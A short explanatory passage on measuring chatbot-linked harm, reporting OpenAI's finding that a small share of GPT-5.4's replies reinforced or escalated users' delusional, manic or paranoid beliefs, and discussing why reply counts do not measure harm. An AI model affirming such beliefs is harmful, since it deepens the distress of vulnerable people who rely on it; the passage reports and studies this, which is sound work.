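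In OpenAI's production data, automated checks found that 5.2 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. This rate counts replies rather than people, and one person in a long delusional episode could receive hundreds of such replies. It also doesn't show whether anyone came to harm. To estimate how many people are harmed, researchers would have to follow a large group of chatbot users from before any problems began, and Morrin and colleagues call for studies of this kind.
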